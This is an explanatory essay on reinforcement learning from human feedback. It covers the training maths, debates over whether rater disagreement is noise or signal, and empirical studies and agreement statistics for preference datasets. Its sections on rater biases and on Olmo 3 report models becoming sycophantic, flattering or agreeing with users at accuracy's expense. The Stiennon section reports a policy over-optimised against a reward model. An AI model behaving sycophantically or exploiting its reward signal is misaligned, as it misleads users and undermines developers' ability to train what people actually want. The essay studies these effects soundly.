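# Whether human feedback on model outputs is a source of noise or a source of value for learned systems

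## How human judgements are used to train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. That gives it knowledge and fluency, but the writing contains poor answers as well as good ones, and prediction alone does not favour the good ones. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The people who compare responses are raters, though many papers call them annotators or labellers.

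*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was an early application to a broad range of written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how it was trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors.

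Raters contradict one another, and sometimes themselves, so some people think their judgements mostly add error and that a model would do better with a cleaner signal. Others think the judgements supply information about what people want that the model could not get anywhere else. Choosing between these views requires knowing how training uses the judgements.

### One comparison from start to finish

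Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A gives three short steps using cold water. Response B is longer and friendlier, but recommends very hot water, which shrinks wool. A rater reads both and picks A.

For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. Each pair, with a record of which response ranked higher, is a preference label.

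Turning preference labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also rely:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s(x,a)}}{e^{s(x,a)} + e^{s(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(s(x,a) - s(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, and $s$ is a score that nobody observes directly. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $a$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.8 gives about 69%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

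The formula already allows for some inconsistency, since it never requires the better response to win every time.

The reward model is a network that estimates the hidden score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model that had learned from the demonstrations, replacing its last layer so that it gave out a single number instead of a next word. Training minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\hat{s}(x_i,a_i) - \hat{s}(x_i,b_i)\big)$$

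$N$ is the number of preference labels, indexed by $i$. For each label, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ is the response the rater chose, $b_i$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\hat{s}$ is the reward model's estimate of the hidden score. Suppose the reward model currently scores response A 0.8 above response B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37 and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, whether by a slip or because of its friendly tone, the loss is 1.17 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large. The less likely a label is under the current scores, the more it changes the reward model, whether or not the label is a mistake.

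The last stage uses no new human labels. The language model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{s}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ is a response that it writes to the prompt $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many such responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The term $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.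 Because a response consists of separate words, the developers cannot simply follow the slope of this objective. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of responses that score well. The rater's opinion about the jumper therefore reaches the policy only as a small change in how the reward model scores other people's questions.

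Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\hat{s}(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. It is far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Solving the equation for $\hat{s}$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula makes $Z(x)$ cancel, because that formula contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

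$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(g(x_i,a_i) - g(x_i,b_i)\big), \qquad g(x,y) = \beta \log\big[\,\pi(y\mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $g$ in place of the estimated score, and the other symbols are the same as before. The quantity $g$ acts as a reward and is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write that response. A DPO update on the jumper question makes response A more probable and response B less so, and the step is larger when the policy ranks B above A. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO makes training simpler, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption about raters, so it does not make a doubtful label more reliable.

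Under the exact solution, a weak penalty also turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in what the model writes. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and 70% of people prefer the first. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes them in the ratio 7 to 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1.

### What raters hand over

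The most common form of feedback is a choice between two responses. Lambert also describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no option for a tie. Raters can also score a single response, for instance from 1 to 5, and a developer can then pair a high-scoring response with a lower one. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters for an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and for yes-or-no flags for faults such as invented facts. Users of finished products press thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two responses. Raters can also write out what is wrong or write a better response themselves, which gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

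Developers commonly discard much of this detail before they train the reward model by reducing a graded choice to a binary one, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label. Lambert also stresses that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on offer. If both answers about the jumper had recommended hot water, the rater would still have picked one, and the label would have looked like any other. According to Lambert's accompanying *Lecture 8*, the reward model's single number reflects honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen.

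### The case against raters and the case for them

Critics who say that raters add indeterminacy make three complaints. The simplest is that raters disagree so often that a label carries little information. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two options at random. To save money, they also had most comparisons labelled only once, so most pairs had no second label to check against the first.

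A second complaint is that raters can share a bias. If most of them favour long answers, flattery or a confident opening line, adding more raters will confirm the preference, and the policy will learn it. Lambert counts wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) among the biases that pass from the data to the finished model. Bias can also come from the designers' instructions to raters. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

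The most radical complaint is that raters often have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that standard practice rests on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Other researchers had already questioned the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, citing some sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. If raters do the same, a better method of combining labels does not help, because some labels reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that disagreement is mainly random error, and that averaging works, when raters share an understanding of the question, hold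 stable views and have a sound way of expressing them. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions.

The opposing case is that human feedback supplies something pretraining does not. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model may learn from pretraining that half the population believes some misconception, without learning that it should not assert the misconception half the time. Someone has to select what the model should produce from everything it can produce. Nobody has managed to write that selection down as a formula, but people can make it case by case, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert considers preference data so rich that training on it is difficult to replace.

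On this view, inconsistency is ordinary measurement error. Labels that are each right only somewhat more often than chance become reliable when thousands are combined. The InstructGPT results support at least part of this. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training on labels that were pure noise could not have produced these results. They are weaker evidence against shared bias, because the new raters may have had the same weaknesses as the original ones.

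### Random error, shared bias and difference of opinion

A canteen asks 100 people to taste two soups and write down the better one. A few mix up the bowls and write the wrong letter. This random error narrows the winner's margin, but with enough tasters it will not change the winner. Now suppose the kitchen happened to serve soup B hotter, and nearly everyone likes hot soup. This shared bias gives B votes that have nothing to do with the recipe, and asking a thousand people instead of a hundred only makes the wrong result look more certain. Or suppose soup A is saltier, and 60 people like salt and 40 do not. Nobody has made a mistake, so more tasters will measure the split more precisely but not remove it, and a moderately salty soup may please neither group.

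Random error, shared bias and real differences in taste can each produce the same vote of 60 to 40 between two soups. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score difference, about 0.4, in each case, so the cause cannot be identified from the score alone. Finding it requires further tests, such as serving the same people twice, serving both soups at the same temperature, or asking who likes salt. A taster who could not tell the soups apart, and chose one only because the form required an answer, does not fit any of these categories exactly. That vote acts like random error if the taster guessed, and like shared bias if most such tasters chose whichever bowl came first.

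### Noise needs a standard

Nobody can call any of the 40 votes a mistake without knowing what the tasting was for, and the same is true of preference labels. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely state what the labels are for, and distinguishes three roles that a rater may have. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In *evidence*, they give the designers independent grounds for believing something about a matter of fact or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, they have standing to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

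Suppose a model's response repeats the offensive words of a popular song. Seven raters out of ten call it offensive and three do not.

If raters are treated as an extension of the designers, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said. If the designers agree with the seven raters who chose "offensive", the three dissenters are wrong, and it makes sense to record "offensive" and discard the disagreement as noise. But the designers may agree with the three, in which case they have no reason to defer to the majority, since the raters were only standing in for them.

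If the judgements are treated as evidence, the count itself is informative, and how to use it depends on the subject. For Coyne, offensiveness is a matter of community standards, so the split suggests that about 70% of the community would object. A single "yes" label would lose that estimate because it leaves out the three dissenters. A question about the correct dose of a medicine, by contrast, has a true answer. If raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more reliable than any one rater, so a single yes-or-no label is defensible.

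When raters are treated as an authority, their judgements count as votes. If ten raters split seven to three, the majority's choice is binding even if it is wrong, and losing the vote does not mean the other three were mistaken. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". The raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers must in some way have consented to their authority. One objection is that raters answer to the company that set up the process, which is unusual for legislators. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them. Majority rule is a natural way to settle the vote, but Coyne thinks it needs a moral argument and cannot follow from statistics alone.

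So the noise rate, the share of labels that contradict the chosen standard, has no single value for these ten labels. It is 30% if the designers agree with the majority and 70% if they agree with the minority. If the raters were voting, there is no error to count. Coyne draws the same conclusion about quality checks. High agreement between raters is a reasonable goal when they are all trying to match one standard, such as the designers' view or a fact. But checking for agreement and scoring raters against answers the designers wrote in advance are both the wrong tests when the purpose is to record the views of a divided public or to let that public decide.

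Coyne classes the feedback in InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with the researchers' labels. By that standard, 73% agreement among raters is a shortfall. Coyne classes the feedback in Anthropic's RLHF paper from the same year as evidence because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. A similar figure would be much less worrying there.

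Many projects leave raters unsure of their role. InstructGPT's instructions asked them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a conscientious rater could take that as a question about company policy, their own convictions or community standards. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement is often low. If so, some of what looks like rater unreliability comes from ambiguous instructions. Coyne proposes splitting the task so that raters follow the designers on tone, report facts on dosage, speak for the community on offensiveness, and decide as representatives whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. That leaves open how much each part should count when they conflict, though a single reward score already sets those weights, usually without anyone having chosen them deliberately.

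## What human feedback has added to trained models

Researchers can measure what preference labels add by training two similar models, one with the labels and one without, and comparing them. The model without the labels should still be trained on demonstrations. A plain pretrained model often does badly only because it hasn't been shown the task, so beating one is weak evidence that preference labels help.

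### Two early experiments at OpenAI

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in a sentence or two. Some models only learned to imitate summaries written by the people who had posted. Others were then trained further with RLHF, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries, most of them made by hired raters. When raters compared the models' summaries with the posters' own, they preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time and those of an imitation-only model ten times its size 43% of the time.

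This advantage came partly from length. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, and the difference in length explains about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, as a substitute for raters. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF model. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the best score, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with the reward model, and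 at a much lower level. The raters therefore supplied information that ROUGE, the standard automatic measure at the time, could not.

As the researchers optimised a policy harder against an early reward model, however, raters liked its summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences. The reward model also had a stronger bias towards longer summaries than the raters did. Given a summary and an improved version that was shorter, people picked the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Some of what looks like bad human judgement in a finished model comes from the reward model's errors in predicting that judgement.

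Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time to collect comparisons, and could not put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations. Their experiment therefore shows that comparisons improved on the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but leaves open whether an hour of comparing is more useful than an hour of careful writing.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted, training InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, which yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were dropped. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

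Both figures reflect InstructGPT's training on demonstrations as well as preference labels. A better measure of the labels' effect is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. This number probably still overstates the effect somewhat. Customers wrote about 11% of the prompts in the demonstration data and about 80% of those in the comparison data, and the final test used customers' prompts. Some of InstructGPT's advantage may therefore come from extra practice on customers' requests during the preference stage.

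### Whether the raters only recognised their own tastes

In the OpenAI experiments, the raters who judged the finished models were largely the same people whose feedback had trained them. A high win rate might therefore show only that the policy had learned what those raters like, and other people might not share their preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues checked this with the raters mentioned earlier, who had produced no training data but still favoured InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. The new raters came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the original raters' 73%.

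The researchers then split the original raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the left-out group. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models kept nearly nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of people whose labels they had never seen.

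This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply memorised the quirks of forty contractors, but weaker evidence about other people's preferences. The five groups had all passed the same screening test, which partly measured agreement with the researchers, and the unscreened newcomers still came from the same labour market. Nobody asked the customers who had written the prompts which answer they had wanted. In InstructGPT's favour, raters applied a slightly different standard in the final evaluation, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas they had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data.

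Tests that do not ask for a preference are more informative here. Ouyang and colleagues ran several on each version of the 175-billion-parameter model:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then preference labels | The same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity when the prompt asks for respect (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
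| Toxicity when the prompt asks for offence | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows results for InstructGPT. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Training on demonstrations alone barely raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, while preference training nearly tripled it. We would have no reason to expect this gain if the labels had taught the model only to please.

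The size of the increase is not reliable, however. Other language models graded these answers, and Ouyang and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that the automatic scores overstated the gains. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small, though statistically significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Raters had still preferred that small model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, so they can evidently like a model much better even when it has not become more truthful.

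The preference labels contributed even less to reducing toxicity. An automatic classifier rated the text as less toxic when the prompt asked for respect, but training on demonstrations alone had already produced the entire reduction. When a prompt asked for offensive text, preference training made the model far more toxic, which would fit the instruction to put helpfulness first, since the model was doing what the user wanted.

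Reading comprehension and translation got worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of the lost performance by continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text alongside the reinforcement learning. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty for moving away from the reference model to a hundred times the default did not remove the losses. Mistaken labels seem unlikely to have caused them, since adding pretraining text helped without changing the labels. The model was losing skills that few of the raters' comparisons involved.

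### Unfamiliar prompts and less varied answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared versions of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. One version had learned only from demonstrations, and another had gone through RLHF. A third method, best-of-16, used the demonstration-trained model to write 16 answers and the reward model to choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had supplied none of the labels, judged the results. For summaries, the researchers reused the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. For general instructions, they used models from AlpacaFarm, an academic project whose reward model also learned from human preferences.

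GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained with RLHF to those of models trained on demonstrations alone, in both summarisation and instruction following, including on material unlike the training data. How much of this advantage came from better generalisation depended on the test. When models trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, the performance of all of them fell by a similar amount. On instructions, RLHF's win rate against the demonstration-trained model rose by about 3.5 points on a moderately unfamiliar set of prompts. RLHF generalised much better on a harder set, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another. One possible reason is that RLHF trains a model on its own responses, including the situations its mistakes lead to, while a model trained by imitation sees only good examples. Kirk and colleagues mention related work that suggests this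 explanation but did not test it.

Using GPT-4 as the judge only partly avoids the circularity. For summaries, the researchers asked it for the ranking most humans would give, and justified this by showing that it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. If raters share a weakness, a judge that predicts their choices well will probably have it too.

The paper's small human check is less encouraging than its main result. Two people judged each model's summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the demonstration-trained model's summary 8% of the time, while the human judges preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred each model's summary 40% of the time, while the human judges preferred the RLHF summary 48% of the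 time and the other model's 40%. With so few examples, gaps of this size could be chance, but they leave some doubt about how much people would have noticed the advantage GPT-4 reported on news.

RLHF also made a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied far less on both measures than those of the model trained on demonstrations, though the two models' summaries contradicted each other about equally often. RLHF reduced variety much less across different posts. The researchers found no clear effect on responses to general instructions, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts.

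Raters' tastes cannot be the whole explanation for the loss of variety. Across different posts, best-of-16 summaries were at least about as varied as the demonstration-trained model's, even though the same reward model had picked them. This suggests that the reinforcement learning, as well as the labels, reduces variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the reference model, performance fell, as expected, but so did the variety of answers to a single prompt. Under the exact solution given earlier, a stronger penalty would keep more of the reference model's variety, so real training evidently does not reach that solution.

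Learning from demonstrations also narrows a model, sometimes more than preference training does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports how the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step, changed during the training of OLMo 2, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In story writing, the demonstration stage cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter version by 42.3%, and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for demonstrations. In another set of models, DPO and PPO had almost the same effect, lowering the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17 and 2.19 respectively. These figures compare training stages, so they don't by themselves show that human labels reduce variety more than other labels do.

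### Preference training without human labels

GPT-3 and the first LLaMA are old models, and a more capable base model might gain less from raters. Recent evidence comes mainly from open projects because, as *Tulu 3* (2024) points out, the developers of most successful models disclose little about their data or training methods. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 models first on demonstrations, then with DPO on preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an order that is now common. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer.

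The developers' paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), tests the effect of skipping the middle stage. It compares two 7-billion-parameter models after 1,000 steps of the final stage, one that had been through DPO and one that had learned only from demonstrations. The model with the DPO stage consistently did better overall. The two scored about the same on tests that the final stage targeted directly, such as the maths benchmark Omega, so automatic checks could make up for the missing preferences where such checks existed.

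No person chose between the responses in Olmo 3's preference data, so the gains from training on it don't show the value of human preference labels. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family wrote the "chosen" response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the "rejected" response. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model usually writing the better answer. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but training it by DPO to prefer those same responses to the smaller model's brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

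If a model can learn something from contrasting two answers that it cannot learn from imitating the better one, then some of what raters seemed to add in 2020 and 2022 may have come from learning by comparison, regardless of who or what compared the answers. It is hard to say how much. Model size is a sensible guide to quality in mathematics and code, where larger models get more answers right, but a much worse guide to whether a joke is funny or an apology sounds sincere. People may also have contributed indirectly, since human preferences could have shaped the Qwen3 models before they wrote responses for Olmo.

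The same caution applies to blaming raters for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through the final stage. The preference data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, even though no human or machine had judged the individual responses in the delta-learning pairs. Raters who enjoy agreement may well make a model sycophantic, but a model can evidently become more sycophantic during DPO without them.

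Removing DPO from Olmo 3 measures the value of a preference stage, but not the value of human raters. To isolate the raters' contribution, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same pairs of responses, once with people choosing the better response and once with a rule such as always choosing the larger model's response.

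## How often raters disagree, and why

Knowing how often raters agree with one another helps in judging what their labels add to those of an automatic rule. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses. If both choose the first response on 38 pairs, both choose the second on 35, and they disagree on the other 27, their agreement rate is 73%.

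Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate the raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. In the example, one rater chose the first response 51 times and the other 52 times, so $p_e$ is $0.51 \times 0.52 + 0.49 \times 0.48$, or about 0.50, and kappa is about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When the two labels are equally common, kappa is $2p_o - 1$.

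Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each flag 10 responses in 100 as unsafe, they will agree on about 82 of the 100 by chance, so an agreement rate of 82% would show no agreement beyond chance. The correction also matters when raters can declare a tie, because a third option makes accidental matches less likely. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) therefore advises against relying on percentages and recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people label different items. Some projects use a weighted kappa, which treats "A is much better" against "B is much better" as a larger disagreement than "A is slightly better" against a tie.

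### From agreement to an error rate

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled their data about 63% of the time on average. The researchers called this poor. It is equivalent to a kappa of 0.26 if the two labels are equally likely. The researchers had judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

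Turning that into an error rate takes some assumptions. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two people each miss it with the same probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (1-2e)^2 = 0.26 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e \approx 0.245$$

Each rater would then mislabel about one pair in four. By the same calculation, InstructGPT's raters, who agreed 73% of the time, would each mislabel about one pair in six.

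Each of these assumptions may be false. The researchers designed the task, so they probably made fewer mistakes by its standard than the crowd workers did. The workers were wrong on 37% of pairs if the researchers were always right, and on about 34% if the researchers were wrong on 10%.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. Agreement would still be 63% if everyone got 26% of the pairs right and guessed at random on the rest, but the average error rate would be 37%. If errors are independent, both groups are equally accurate on each pair, and nobody does worse than chance, the average error rate must be between 24.5% and 37%.

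People who share a bias make correlated errors. If researchers and workers both tend to pick the longer answer, agreement rises while accuracy falls, and the true error rate could be well above 37%. Many pairs also have no right answer. Anthropic let its workers interpret helpfulness for themselves, so some of the disagreement presumably came from two people wanting different things, in which case neither was mistaken.

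A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, so people are also wrong to read agreement rates as a limit on how well a model can do. If 80% of people prefer report A, two people picked at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.64 plus 0.04), while a model that always picks A will agree with 80% of people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a dataset in which three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. Under the equal-error assumptions above, however, a perfect model would match a single expert's label about 83% of the time. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it had more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

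### Agreement in the main preference datasets

Published figures on rater disagreement measure different things. Some compare raters with researchers, some compare raters with each other, and a few compare a rater's answer with the same person's earlier answer.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports levels of agreement for crowd workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately and for those who gave one overall preference. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, people checked 300 pairs of responses, with the two responses in each pair coming from different models. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously released with only combined labels. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students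 judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data in two formats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days.

In the table, kappas in brackets are simple conversions that assume two equally likely labels.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, on summaries | 73% | (0.46) |
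| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with one another | 72.6% | (0.45) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | New raters with one another | 77.3% | (0.55) |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | (0.26) |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, one overall preference | 61.7% | (0.23) |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | (0.38) |
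| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, safety only | 66.5% | (0.33) |
| *TaP* | Raters with one another | nearly 80% | (0.60) |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per pair | 71.4% | 0.43 (Fleiss) |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair | not given | 0.27 (weighted) |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per pair | not given | 0.39 (weighted) |
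| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students per pair, ties allowed | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same student in two formats | 60% | 0.50 (weighted) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person three days later | 68.0% | (0.36) |

The students' 59% agreement is better than it looks beside the other percentages because they could also choose "neither". With the mix of answers they gave, chance alone would produce about 36% agreement.

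How often raters agree depends as much on the responses they compare as on the raters themselves. Raters agree more easily when one response is plainly better, and projects differ in how often that happens. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how similar the two responses in each pair were. They found many more pairs of nearly identical quality in HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 paper, than in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. Low agreement on Anthropic's data may therefore partly reflect pairs that were hard to choose between. Developers can also make a dataset look better by leaving out the hard cases. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, excluded pairs on which raters strongly disagreed.

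### Why published noise ratios vary so much

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a noise ratio of 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP, a collection of Reddit replies. Its estimates for three other datasets are much lower: 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

Pan and colleagues calculated these figures without comparing raters. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with what a classifier predicts from the rest of the data. The noise ratio is the share of samples it flagged.

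Such a ratio depends on how predictable the labels are, which is different from how correct they are. If every rater favoured long answers, a classifier could learn that preference and Cleanlab would flag very few labels. But if a third of raters preferred short answers for good reasons, Cleanlab might flag many of their labels. A language model, rather than human raters, labelled UltraFeedback, so its 6.1% reflects how predictable that model's labels are.

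Pan and colleagues also work with scores for single responses, whereas a preference label only records which of two responses was better. A good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same "rejected" label as a terrible answer that lost to a mediocre one. A classifier that evaluates one response at a time will predict such labels poorly even if the raters made no mistakes. This probably explains some of the gap between the two comparison datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, and the three with ratings, though Pan and colleagues did not test this.

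The agreement figures are a rough check on the 39% estimate. If two people each mislabelled 39% of Anthropic's pairs independently, they would agree only 52% of the time, well below the reported 63%. The estimate is close to the 37% error rate that would follow if the researchers were always right, but this may well be a coincidence, because Pan and colleagues didn't use the researchers' choices.

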